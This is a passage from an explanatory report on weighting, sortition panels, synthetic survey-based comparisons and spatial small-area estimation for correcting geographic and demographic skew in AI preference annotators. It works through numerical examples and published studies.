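But weighting makes the estimate worse if the original bias is small. With these weights and 1,000 annotators, weighting helps only if the bias is more than about 2 points. In the rearranged example, where recruitment was just as uneven but 55.1% of the pool preferred the direct answer, weighting would remove a bias of 0.1 points and raise the standard error from 1.6 points to 2.5. Weighting would also make the estimate worse for a pair of proofs on which every region agrees, because there would be no regional bias to remove.

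Weighting becomes more useful as the sample grows, because a larger sample reduces standard errors but not bias. With 10,000 annotators in the same proportions, the break-even point falls to about 0.6 points.

Kish's formula assumes that annotators choose independently. If chance local influences create a correlation of 0.02 between choices in the same region, as in the earlier example, the standard error is about 0.04 with or without weights. The unweighted average depends heavily on the local influences in regions A and B, and weighting spreads that dependence over six regions.

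### Trimming large weights

Analysts often cap the largest weights, which is called trimming. This table shows the effect in the six-region example:

| Largest weight allowed | Estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 0.644 | 9.4 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 0.564 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| No cap | 0.550 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

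A weight cap of 4 affects only region F. It raises the effective sample size from 379 to 531 and leaves the total error almost unchanged. A cap of 2 also affects D and E, and the bias it brings back outweighs the gain in precision.

An analyst working with real data can calculate the standard errors but not the bias, so choosing a cap requires some guesswork. The same cap also has to work for every prompt in a preference dataset. A tight cap suits prompts on which regions agree, but it would bring back the most bias on prompts on which they disagree.

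### Putting the weights into the loss

To train a reward model on weighted data, a developer multiplies each annotator's contribution to the loss by their weight:

loss = (1 / Σω) × Σᵢ ωᵢ × (1/Nᵢ) × Σⱼ −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The inner sum runs over the Nᵢ comparisons that annotator i made. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses this form with DPO, which replaces the difference in scores with a quantity calculated from the chatbot's own probabilities. Its weights come from a lottery for choosing a representative panel, but post-stratification weights can be used instead. On a single pair that everyone judged, the loss is then smallest when the model predicts the weighted share. In the six-region example, the direct answer would lead by 0.20 instead of 0.59.

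Dividing by Nᵢ gives two people with the same weight the same total influence, however many comparisons each one made. Suppose annotators in A make 10 comparisons each and those in F make 50. Without the division, F would have five times as much influence as A even after post-stratification.

But with this division, a person's only comparison would count 50 times as much as each comparison by someone with the same weight who made 50. If one person's choices on different prompts are only weakly correlated, this wastes a lot of information. Sana and colleagues mention clipping as a way to control the variance when a few people's weights become very large.

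Training in small batches reduces F's influence. Sana and colleagues divide the loss in each batch by the batch's total weight to keep the size of the updates stable. In random batches of 32 comparisons, with one per annotator, about half would include nobody from F. F would on average get about 14% of the influence instead of a sixth, because its weight also increases the total whenever it appears. Larger batches largely remove this distortion.

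Developers can also copy comparisons instead of changing the loss. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the post-stratification weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and repeats each annotation that many times. If the smallest weight becomes 1, annotations from A to F appear 1, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 20 times. Rounding changes the estimate only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.546. The copies contain no new information, so the developer must keep all copies of an annotation together in either the training data or the test data.

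Whichever method developers use, survey weights balance the dataset as a whole, not each sample. HelpSteer3 keeps only three judgements per sample, so most samples would have none from a region that supplies 2% of the annotators. Weighting can help on those samples only if the model applies what it learned from that region's choices on other samples.

### When weighting works

Weighting removes the bias if, within each cell, annotators have the same average preference as non-annotators. Survey statisticians usually state a stronger condition, called "missing at random", under which participation is independent of preference within each cell.

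Suppose the annotators in region F don't represent its residents, because 40% of residents prefer the direct answer but 60% of the people who become annotators do. With 20 annotators from the region, this difference shifts the overall estimate by 0.4 percentage points before weighting and 3.3 points after. Weighting makes this error about eight times as large, though the weighted estimate of 0.583 is still much better than the unweighted one.

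The second condition is that no cell is empty. If F had no annotators, calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. Because E and F have similar preferences, an analyst could merge them and let E's annotators represent both, which would give an estimate of 0.553. But if D, E and F were all missing and C had to represent all four regions, the estimate would be 0.643, about as wrong as with no weighting. PRISM has the same problem on a larger scale, since none of its participants reported living in India, China or Indonesia.

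Weighting also assumes that the recorded answers are accurate. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes this about methods for making nonprobability surveys more representative. Weighting can't correct the effects of an instruction that every office received, or of the task's design. In an experiment by Beck, annotators labelled hate speech differently depending on whether two questions appeared on one screen or on separate screens.

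False claims about location are especially harmful when the group is small. If 1% of the annotators outside F said they lived there, these ten people would make up about a third of F's apparent annotators, and weighting would give them more than 5% of the influence on the result.

### Tests on online surveys

Mercer and colleagues at Pew Research Center tested weighting on more than 30,000 interviews from three companies whose respondents had signed up online. They compared the results with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys, such as how many people vote or volunteer. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting. Adjusting for age, sex, race, education and region reduced it by less than 1 point. Adding variables linked to politics, such as party and voter registration, reduced it by a further 1.4 points on average.

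The choice of method mattered much less. More complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points, and the best result overall still had an average error of 6 points. A larger sample didn't help much either. Raking 8,000 interviews instead of 2,000 reduced the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias stayed at 6.3 points.

Weighting by place can fail badly, as vaccine surveys showed in 2021. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues examined a Facebook survey with about 250,000 responses a week and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 per round. By late May, the Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one dose, when the true figure was 53%, according to Harvard University's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The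 Census survey's estimate was 14 points too high.

Both surveys weighted their responses by state, age and sex. The Facebook survey didn't adjust for education or race, and even after weighting, people without a college degree were under-represented by nearly 20 points. But the Census survey adjusted for both and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political views and rural residence may explain some of the remaining error, since neither survey weighted by party or by location within a state. In April, the Facebook survey's weekly estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

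A third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses per round but was off by about 4 points in May. Ipsos recruited people by post from a random list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. When the researchers reweighted one round from March by age and gender alone, the estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. The difference in recruitment therefore mattered more than the difference in weights.

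A simulation in *Alternative selection mechanisms in online surveys* (2025) shows why results vary so much. It created an artificial population of 100,000 from a German survey, drew samples in which some people were more likely to take part, and estimated how the population had voted. This table shows the total error across seven party categories and non-voters, in percentage points:

| Who takes part | No weights | Raked on demographics | Raked on demographics and attitudes |
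|---|---|---|---|
| People online at least three hours a day | 15.3 | 8.9 | 4.6 |
| Anyone, but heavy internet users more often | 17.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| People who post about politics | 22.2 | 23.1 | 13.4 |
| Heavy internet users interested in politics | 21.1 | 11.3 | 10.6 |

A statistical test using only demographics rejected the missing-at-random condition in every case except the first. Raking still roughly halved the error in two of those three cases, so weights can help even when the condition doesn't hold exactly. But they slightly increased the error for people who post about politics, because demographics poorly predict who does so. If people become annotators because they already like chatbots, weighting by country and age could fail in the same way.

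*A Demonstration of Propensity-Score Weighting to Adjust a Social Media Nonprobability Sample* (Pollard, Robbins and Griswold, 2026) compared 822 Twitter users with a random sample of Americans. After weighting by demographics, use of technology and political ideology, the two samples agreed on 25 of 27 attitudes. Part of this agreement may reflect lower precision, since unequal weights make differences harder to detect in a sample of that size.

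Rohr, Silber and Felderer (2025) studied eight German surveys in *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates* and found that weighting only somewhat improved the less rigorous ones. Three of the surveys used the same online panel and still differed noticeably, so a developer that hires annotators twice from one vendor may get two different pools.

Fake respondents may explain some of the error that remains after weighting. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* applied the same weighting procedure to six samples from 2021. The average error was 5.8 points for the three samples whose members had signed up online and 2.6 points for the three whose members were recruited at random. In the samples that people had signed up for, 8% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, as did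 19% of those who said they were Hispanic. In the random samples, the figures were 1–2%.

AI has added to the problem. In the conference talk *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026), the pollster Gary Langer cites a study that found signs of AI bots in 6–20% of responses from most of the online panels it tested, and in 41% from another. The 6% was for Prolific, which also supplied PRISM's participants.

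Survey researchers could detect many of these errors because official records exist for vaccination and voting. There are no official records of how many people prefer direct answers from a chatbot, so a developer would need its own benchmark to check its weights. For instance, it could ask a random sample of the target population to judge some of the same pairs.

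## What happens when models are trained on weighted or representative annotators?

Models trained on more representative annotators have done somewhat better in a few tests, but no published experiment appears to have shown that correcting a geographic skew improves a reward model. The closest experiment balanced its annotators on seven characteristics, but not on location.

Much of the evidence also concerns chat models. Sana and colleagues trained language models directly on comparisons with DPO, which skips the reward model, and so did *PLURAL*. Two other studies worked on reward models. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two reward models to score different groups' views more equally, and *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) adjusted a reward model's scores to fit each annotator.

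| Study | What the researchers changed | What the main results concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sana and colleagues | Which annotators counted, and how much | Trained chat models |
| Kirk and colleagues | Who chose among 21 existing models | Existing chat models, without training |
| *PLURAL* | Where the comparisons came from | Trained chat models |
| Li and colleagues | Scores for different groups' views | Reward models |
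| Raj | How scores convert into each annotator's ratings | Reward models |

### A panel chosen by lottery

For Democratic Preference Optimization, Sana and colleagues chose a panel from PRISM's annotators by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the group resemble the population. Citizens' assemblies often choose their members this way. The quotas were meant to make the panel representative of US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each quota allowed a relative deviation of 10%, so a group that makes up half the population could fill between 45% and 55% of the places. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people.

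Many panels satisfy such quotas. The researchers set the odds of a lottery among them to make the lowest chance any person has of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Two people with the same seven attributes have the same chance.

For the "hard" version, they drew one panel from this lottery and trained only on its comparisons. For the "soft" version, they kept all 1,394 annotators and weighted each by their chance of selection, so someone with a 20% chance counted twice as much as someone with a 10% chance.

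The test came from a different group of people. About 1,000 US adults had earlier proposed and voted on rules for an AI system, which produced a list of 75 principles. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle and ranked the answers of five versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, repeating each ranking five times. The table shows how many of the other four versions each one beat on average:

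| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Versions beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | 1.49 |

The panel's model won 61.8% of direct comparisons with the model trained on the unweighted full pool, and the weighted model won 52.0% (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%).

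### Why did the panel beat the weights?

Sana and colleagues conclude that collecting preferences from representative annotators works better than correcting the data afterwards. But they selected their panel from existing data, so their approach was also a correction made after collection.

The panel's large lead is also puzzling given their own proof that the training loss for a panel, averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, equals the loss for the weighted pool. Both methods therefore represent the same population on average, and weighting uses ten times as many comparisons. If representativeness were the main reason for the panel's success, the weighted model should have done about as well, but its lead over the unweighted pool was only about a seventh of the panel's (0.08 versus 0.53).

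Even that small lead may not come entirely from the weights. Only the weighted version adjusted for how many comparisons each person had made, so prolific annotators had more influence in the unweighted one. Giving each annotator equal influence in the unweighted version would separate the two effects.

The rest of the panel's lead may be due to chance. The researchers drew a single panel, and their confidence intervals reflect variation in the questions and rankings, not in who was on the panel. Another panel that met the same quotas might have done much better or worse, just as PRISM's ranking of models was unstable in samples of 100 people.

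Repetition may also explain the panel's result. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so each of the panel's comparisons came up about 20 times and each of the full pool's only twice. The versions trained on the fewest annotators did best, and their data was also repeated most often. When the researchers shortened the panel's training to about 12 repetitions, its score barely changed (2.44), so any benefit from repetition would have to come mostly from those first 12. The experiment had no control model trained for equally long on comparisons from 145 randomly chosen annotators, which would have shown whether the quotas mattered at all.

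### A US panel with 56 people from the US study

Only 56 of the 145 people on the "US" panel came from PRISM's US study, while 27 came from the British one and 62 from elsewhere. The panel had no quota for location, so a married, middle-aged Christian in Britain could take the place of an American with the same attributes. Sana and colleagues describe this as a compromise, because restricting the pool to the United States would have made the quotas harder to meet.

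A panel like this can meet every quota and still misjudge American preferences. Suppose 60% of Americans prefer an answer, compared with 50% of people elsewhere who match them on all seven attributes. Because 39% of the panel's members are from the United States, it would put American support at about 54%. Weighting by the same lottery has the same problem, because the selection probabilities don't account for location either.

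The results don't show whether this matters in practice. Even on principles written by Americans, the model trained on PRISM's representative US sample lost to the panel's model in 57.6% of comparisons. Location may have little effect on preferences about such principles, or the test may mostly measure general answer quality, since all the models started from a base model that hadn't been trained to chat. Chance in sampling and the extra repetitions could also have hidden an advantage for the American sample.

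The AI judge adds further uncertainty. GPT-5.2's five rankings of the same answers mostly agreed, but a consistent judge can still be inaccurate, as the study of European submissions on AI regulation showed. Longer answers won 53.7% of comparisons. If that preference applied equally to every pair of models, it could explain the weighted model's 52.0% win rate if that model gave the longer answer about three-quarters of the time. It's too weak to explain the panel's 61.8%. The researchers randomised the order of the answers, so a bias towards any position shouldn't favour one model.

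The approaches ranked in the same order for all three models, which were Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Weighting's lead over the unweighted pool grew with model size, from 0.04 to 0.08, but the panel's lead over the full pool did not grow consistently (0.49, 0.56 and 0.53). If all three models were trained on the same panel, as seems likely, their similar results don't show that another panel would have done as well.

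### Letting a sample choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when a small group picks one existing model for everyone, which avoided the complications of training. They repeatedly drew a group from PRISM's representative US sample and imposed the model that group rated highest on average on the whole sample. They measured "welfare" both by the average rating people gave that model and by how often they rated it highest among the models they saw at the start of a conversation. They ran the same experiment separately for Britain.

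The groups contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the full sample, or 100 people who were all men, all white or all aged 45 and over. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a worse model. Restricting the group to one kind of person also tended to leave everyone else worse off. For the US population as a whole, groups of men did worse than mixed groups of the same size, and were never more likely to reach any given level of welfare.

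Groups of white people were an exception. Their choices appeared to be better for the population as a whole than those of representative groups, but worse for people who weren't white. An analyst who looked only at the overall average would prefer the less representative group. One possible explanation is that 100 white people give a more precise estimate of what the white majority prefers than a mixed group of 100 does, but less information about everyone else.

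The most popular model in the US sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred another model more than half the time. Even a perfect sample would therefore leave the problem of how to combine conflicting preferences.

The experiment doesn't test the effect of geography, because the people choosing and the people affected always lived in the same country. The same method could show how well a model chosen by Americans suits South Africans, although most of PRISM's national samples are too small for a precise answer.

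### Preference data from national surveys

Neither a panel nor weights can represent a country that has no annotators. *PLURAL* instead builds synthetic comparisons from an existing survey, the Integrated Values Survey. The survey combines two long-running programmes and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, including many missing from PRISM. Its national samples are representative and usually include at least 1,200 people. Trained interviewers met the participants face to face.

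The researchers kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live or what they should value, and dropped those about factual beliefs or personal habits. They then selected 100 people in each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For each person and question group, a language model read the person's answers and demographic profile, then wrote five realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. A second step expanded the replies to resemble a chatbot's.

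To check how much information survived the conversion, the researchers tried to predict which of five countries a person came from. They were right 89.4% of the time with the original survey answers and 78.0% with the synthetic comparisons, compared with 20% for guessing. The conversion roughly doubled the error rate but kept most of the difference between countries. Some of the accuracy with the synthetic comparisons may come from local details that the language model added, though the researchers tried to cancel these out by comparing each preferred reply with the rejected one. The spread of values within each country also changed little.

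The researchers next trained a separate version of a Llama chat model for each of the five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. An AI judge scored the models' answers to 900 dilemmas on nine cultural dimensions, such as competitiveness and respect for hierarchy. The researchers compared these scores with those from a survey of middle managers in each country. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), relative to the original model. Telling the original model where the user came from reduced it by only 1.4–6.3%, which wasn't statistically significant.

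The survey answers themselves seem to matter. With equal amounts of data for India, synthetic comparisons based on survey respondents cut the error by 18.1%, while those based on invented personas cut it by 7.0%.

But the five trained models resembled each other much more than the five countries do. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, or 30% with supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO. Much of the improvement might therefore come from a change that all five models shared. Scoring each model against the other countries' profiles would show how much of the improvement was specific to each country.

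The 176 human evaluators partly confirmed the result. They judged which of two answers was more typical of values in their country, not which one they preferred. Overall, they chose the trained model over the original 66% of the time. They chose it 57% of the time over a model trained on Community Alignment, which had far more comparisons for each country. That result was not statistically significant overall, but it was for India alone (62%). The researchers also picked the 36 questions on which the models' automated scores differed most, so the differences on ordinary questions are probably smaller. They couldn't run the evaluation in Malaysia or Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few people there, so synthetic data is hard to check in the places where recruitment gaps make it attractive.

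Synthetic text has other drawbacks. A language model has to infer what someone's views on work or family imply for a specific request, and may produce stereotypes. The researchers found occasional details unrelated to the culture in question. They also kept values that many developers would reject. If a respondent thought that men had more right to a job than women, the preferred reply contains an argument for that view. And a survey about values doesn't measure whether people like direct answers, long answers or bullet points. Synthetic text could supplement comparisons by real annotators in under-represented countries, but it can't replace them for questions of style.

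### Making a reward model treat groups more equally

Li and colleagues tested nine existing reward models on PRISM and measured how often each agreed with participants about which of two answers was better. The gap between the locations with the highest and lowest agreement ranged from 2.7 to 8.1 percentage points across the models and was statistically significant for eight of the nine.

These gaps are probably less certain than they look. The significance tests don't appear to account for comparisons being clustered by participant. Chance alone would also produce a gap between the best and worst of several groups, and a larger one when some groups are small. Some locations may have supplied harder prompts.

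To reduce the gaps, the researchers had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group might. They then fine-tuned two reward models to give paired answers from different groups similar scores:

loss = (1 − λ) × average of (r₁ − r₂)² + λ × (change in parameters)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and λ controls how close the reward model stays to its original parameters. If λ were zero, the model could minimise the loss by giving every answer the same score.

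The average gap in agreement between groups, across nine characteristics including location, fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for a reward model based on Gemma and from 5.5 to 3.1 for one based on Llama. But both became less accurate on standard tests, with scores in the four categories falling by 3 to 6 points for the Gemma model and 5 to 11 for the Llama model. Some of the improvement in fairness may come from this loss of accuracy, since a reward model that guessed at random would agree with every group half the time and have no gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can fall for groups that the original model served well.

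This method has a different aim from survey weighting. If 90% of a population held one view and 10% another, weighting would preserve that imbalance, whereas equalising the scores would favour neither view. Equalising may be sensible for controversial questions, but it doesn't estimate what the population prefers. The method also uses GPT-4o to generate each group's views instead of collecting them from its members. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) builds fairness constraints into a reward model's training instead of adding them afterwards.

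### Adjusting scores for each annotator

Raj makes a correction for individuals, with no regional or demographic groups. Some people give generous ratings and others use only part of the scale, so the method fits a separate line for each annotator:

predicted rating = α × reward score + β

The offset β describes how generously the person rates, and the slope α describes how strongly their ratings follow the reward model. Estimates based on only a few ratings are unreliable, so the method pulls them towards the average for all annotators, much as MRP does for regions with little data. With the variances Raj estimated for PRISM, a person's own data would get about 56% of the weight in their adjusted offset if they gave 6 ratings, and about 91% if they gave 48.

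For 1,394 PRISM participants, the typical error in predicting a rating on the 100-point scale was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with the adjusted lines. The adjusted lines reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the shared line. When Raj held out whole conversations, the reduction was 5.9%.

The correction doesn't change which answer the reward model predicts a person will prefer, because a line with a positive slope keeps answers in the same order. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without the correction. Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which don't affect comparisons. Changing the slopes changes the size of the gap between two scores, which can affect how a chatbot learns from them.

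Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel comparisons and train new chat models. Accuracy on comparisons from people left out of training rose 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model in a single run and an average of 12.9 points for a Mistral model over seven runs. These results concern the chat models and don't show whether any region benefited more than another.

Region didn't significantly predict participants' slopes or offsets. Of the six characteristics Raj tested, only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variance in offsets. This seems to conflict with the location gaps that Li and colleagues found in the same dataset. However, Raj's reward model had been trained on PRISM itself, and the analysis used one slope and one offset per person, which avoided counting repeated ratings as independent evidence. Two regions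 could also have similar average slopes and still disagree about particular answers.

The adjustment made predictions worse for 28% of participants. It most changes the estimates for people with few ratings, and Raj warns that this could erase real differences if those people come disproportionately from under-represented groups. The method reliably beats a single shared line only when it has at least five ratings from a person, so it can't help with people in regions that have supplied no annotators.

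## Which errors do spatial methods catch, and which do survey weights catch?

Survey weights correct skew in characteristics that an analyst has recorded and can compare with population totals. Spatial methods can reveal that the weights omit an important regional characteristic, but they can't show on their own whether the annotator pool over-represents any group. Combining the two can improve estimates for regions with few annotators if neighbouring regions are alike. Neither approach helps if annotators saw only answers too similar to reveal their disagreements, and neither can determine whose preferences should count.

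### Three changes to the six-region example

Suppose a developer weights the 1,000 annotators by age and gender but not by region. In every region, half the annotators are women, which matches the population, but 70% are under 40, compared with 45% of the population. Raking gives each younger annotator a weight of 0.64 and each older one a weight of 1.83. Because the age mix is the same everywhere, regions A and B keep 70% of the total weight. If age and gender don't affect the choice, the estimate stays at 0.644 instead of moving to the true share, 0.55. The weighted pool matches the population exactly on age and gender, but the unequal weights cut the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 770.

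A map of the residuals can help identify a missing variable. A model based on age and gender predicts 0.644 for everyone, so the average residual falls from +0.056 in region A to −0.244 in region F. Moran's I for the residuals is 0.71, the same as for the raw shares. This clustering suggests that the missing variable is regional, and adding region to the weights brings the estimate to 0.55.

Ben-David drew a related map of US census form returns by subtracting the predictions of a model without neighbourhood information from those of a model with it. The differences formed broad blocks, with neighbourhood information raising the predicted non-return rate across much of Texas and the south-central states and lowering it across the upper Midwest. A similar map of preferences could show where people's choices differ from what their demographics predict.

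Now suppose that annotators in every region favour direct answers 10 percentage points more than other residents do. One possible cause is experience with chatbots. If daily users make up 70% of annotators but only 30% of residents, and they favour direct answers 25 points more than other people in their region, the gap is 0.40 × 25 = 10 points. The estimate then depends on which variables the weights include:

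| Weights based on | Estimate | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.744 | 19.4 |
| Region | 0.650 | 10.0 |
| Daily use | 0.644 | 9.4 |
| Region and daily use | 0.550 | 0 |

Moran's I is 0.71 with or without this gap, because adding 10 points to every region also raises the average by 10 points. Even if the gap existed only in A, B and C, it would be 0.70. Weighting can remove the error, but the developer has to think to ask about daily use, know how common it is in the population, and assume that annotators who use chatbots daily resemble other daily users. Adding weights for daily use to the regional weights also reduces the effective sample size from 379 to about 215.

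If nobody knows which trait is causing the gap, an analyst can sometimes estimate its size from an outside benchmark. *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data* (2026) compared survey estimates with the 2020 results in US congressional districts, then used the differences to correct the estimates for 2024. The typical error in the Republican vote share was 4.1 points, versus 7.8 for the best alternative that ignored district demographics. But the estimates were still 1.62 points too low on average, because the gap had grown since 2020. A correction based on how people judged one generation of chatbots could likewise become outdated.

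Finally, suppose that only the number of annotators in each region changes. With equal numbers, the pool's average is 0.55. With the original numbers it is 0.644, and if we reverse them, so that F supplies 400 annotators and A supplies 20, it is 0.456. Moran's I on the true regional shares is 0.71 in all three cases, because the formula doesn't include the number of annotators. Strong autocorrelation can therefore occur without sampling bias. Bias can also occur when there is no positive autocorrelation. If the regions lay in the order A, E, C, F, B, D, Moran's I would be −0.92, but the original pool's average would still be off by 9.4 points.

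### What each method can and can't do

The table assumes that the dataset records where annotators live:

| Source of error | Spatial methods | Survey weights |
|---|---|---|
| Some regions supply too many annotators | Show whether preferences cluster, but not whether the pool is skewed | Correct the error if they include region |
| The weights omit a regional variable | Detect it if neighbouring regions are alike | Miss it |
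| Annotators differ from residents by the same amount everywhere | Miss it | Correct the error if they include the trait responsible |
| One office gives its staff unusual instructions | May show a cluster that looks like local taste | Miss it, and can magnify it |
| A region has few annotators | Reduce noise by borrowing from neighbours | Often increase noise |
| Annotators in the same area make correlated choices | Measure the correlation, which allows a wider confidence interval | Miss it |
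| A region has no annotators | Offer a guess based on neighbours | Can't correct it without letting another region stand in |
| The answers are too alike | Miss it | Miss it |
| The developer chose the wrong target population | Miss it | Reproduce the mistake |

Weights and spatial methods have opposite effects when a region has few annotators. Post-stratification gives the 20 annotators in F so much influence that a chance result among them can noticeably change the overall estimate. Spatial smoothing reduces the influence of such results but can introduce bias.

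### Borrowing from neighbouring regions

Small-area estimation means estimating something in places with few respondents. The standard method, the Fay-Herriot model of 1979, averages a region's own share with a prediction based on the region's characteristics, such as its age structure, or on its neighbours. The region's own share gets a weight λ, as in MRP. *A Spatial Fay-Herriot Model* (2026) explains that this weighting makes regions with noisier data rely more on the prediction.

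Suppose that 12 of the 20 annotators in F choose the direct answer by chance, so that the observed share is 0.60 instead of the true 0.40. With λ at 0.55, pulling this share towards the population average of 0.55 gives an estimate of 0.58. Pulling it towards the 0.42 in neighbouring E with the same λ gives 0.52, which reduces the error from 20 points to 12.

Setting λ requires knowing how uncertain the region's own share is, and *Small Area Estimation of Health Outcomes* (2020) notes that reliable estimates of this uncertainty may not exist for areas with few respondents. If all seven of PRISM's participants in Portugal chose the same answer, the usual formula would give a sampling variance of zero, and the model would then use Portugal's share without adjustment.

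MRP can borrow from neighbours too. The spatial version divides each region's effect into two parts:

region effect = s × (√(1 − m) × independent part + √m × spatial part)

Here s sets the overall size of regional differences, and m is the fraction of their variance that follows the map. The model pulls each region's spatial part toward the average of its neighbours', more strongly for regions with more neighbours. It estimates m from the data, and if m is near 0, the result is ordinary MRP.

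In *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) tested the spatial version of MRP on a simulated survey of 52 areas in Massachusetts, where preferences varied fairly smoothly across the map. They changed the share of responses from 17 adjoining areas near Boston from 5% to 82%. The spatial version reduced bias in almost all of the areas. The reduction was greatest, at more than 10%, when the Boston areas were heavily over-represented. With 500 responses, this left only two or three for each area in the rest of the state. However, the spatial version beat ordinary MRP less consistently when oversampling was severe. When the simulated preferences had no spatial pattern, the two versions gave nearly the same estimates, so allowing for a pattern did little harm.

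Spatial methods may improve a single worldwide reward model less than regional ones. In a related simulation, Gao and colleagues treated adjacent age groups as neighbours. This improved the estimates for individual groups, but usually made almost no difference to the population average. It helped with 12 age groups but not noticeably with three or six, so a dataset covering five countries may have too few places to benefit.

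Moran's I can help an analyst decide whether to use a spatial model. *Smoothed Model-Assisted Small Area Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that spatial effects can improve estimates when the other variables leave a geographic pattern unexplained. An analyst can check for such a pattern by mapping the residuals.

Lin and Warren (2026), in *On the Need for Spatial Random Effects in Bayesian Regression Models*, show that spatial and non-spatial models converge on the same estimate of a variable's effect as the number of observations per area grows. An analyst with thousands of annotators in each country could therefore estimate the effect of age without a spatial model. But for variables that are the same for everyone in a country, such as national income, the analyst would still need a spatial model no matter how many annotators there were.

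MRP also doesn't always balance a sample better than raking. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, developed a way to approximate an MRP estimate with a set of weights, so analysts can compare the two methods directly. They applied it to a Twitter survey of 4,364 women about whether they had kept their surnames when they married. The raw figure was 46%, MRP gave 29% and raking gave 26%. MRP's estimate was more precise, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for raking. But its weights left a substantial imbalance in the combinations of education and decade of marriage, which raking happened to balance. A developer could use the same method to check whether MRP still under-represents, say, older people in a particular region.

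### When borrowing misleads

Neighbouring regions are poor predictors of each other across a sharp cultural border. The largest step in the six-region example is between C, at 0.62, and D, at 0.48. Suppose D had only 20 annotators, of whom 48% chose the direct answer, and the model counted C as its only neighbour. The model would estimate about 0.54 for D, wrongly showing a preference for direct answers in a region that leans towards hedged ones. Adding E as a second neighbour would lower the estimate to 0.50.

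Places that differ from everything around them cause a similar problem. Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, simulated 49 areas on a grid and compared three ways of stabilising noisy estimates. One pulls each area towards a general prediction, and another towards its neighbours. The third, called the horseshoe, pulls ordinary areas strongly towards the general prediction but leaves extreme ones almost unchanged. The table shows the average squared error as a fraction of the error from using each area's own data alone:

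| True pattern | General prediction | Neighbours | Horseshoe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth change across the map | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Six exceptional areas, the rest ordinary | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Differences unrelated to location | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Using data from neighbouring areas helped most on the smooth map, but only slightly more than the general prediction did. It did worst when a few areas were exceptional, and the error grew the more those areas stood out, because the model pulled their estimates towards those of their surroundings. Smoothing would likewise have hidden part of the gap between the Netherlands and its neighbours in the survey about using AI for emotional support.

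Real maps can be smooth enough for data from neighbouring areas to improve predictions a lot. When Bhadra and Polson predicted lip cancer rates in Scottish districts they had left out of the data, the squared error was 0.42 using neighbours and 0.67 using the general prediction. We don't yet know whether preferences about AI answers look more like this map or the one with exceptional areas.

A good average score can also hide errors at a border. In another simulation by Bhadra and Polson, a curved fault line divided a grid of 1,024 cells. A conventional smoother and a small neural network had similar overall squared errors of 0.080 and 0.083, but near the fault the smoother's error was 0.399 and the network's was 0.243. However, the network needed a grid that large. Bhadra and Polson warn that a network of this size would badly overfit a map with only dozens of areas, which is much closer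 to the size of a map of countries.

Another option is to estimate the borders from the data. In *Small Area Estimation under Spatial Regimes*, Maranzano, Mattera and Sugasawa (2026) developed a model that divides a map into clusters and borrows information only within each one. They tested it on simulated data for 256 farming areas in northern Italy, using three true clusters. With a moderate preference for keeping neighbours together, it reduced the typical error by 12–22% in five of six designs, compared with a model that treated the whole map alike. It did not help when the simulated pattern changed smoothly. Too strong a preference for keeping neighbours together merged clusters that were really different. The number of clusters was also hard to choose. At one moderate setting, a standard statistical criterion picked the correct number in only 9–45% of runs, depending on the design.

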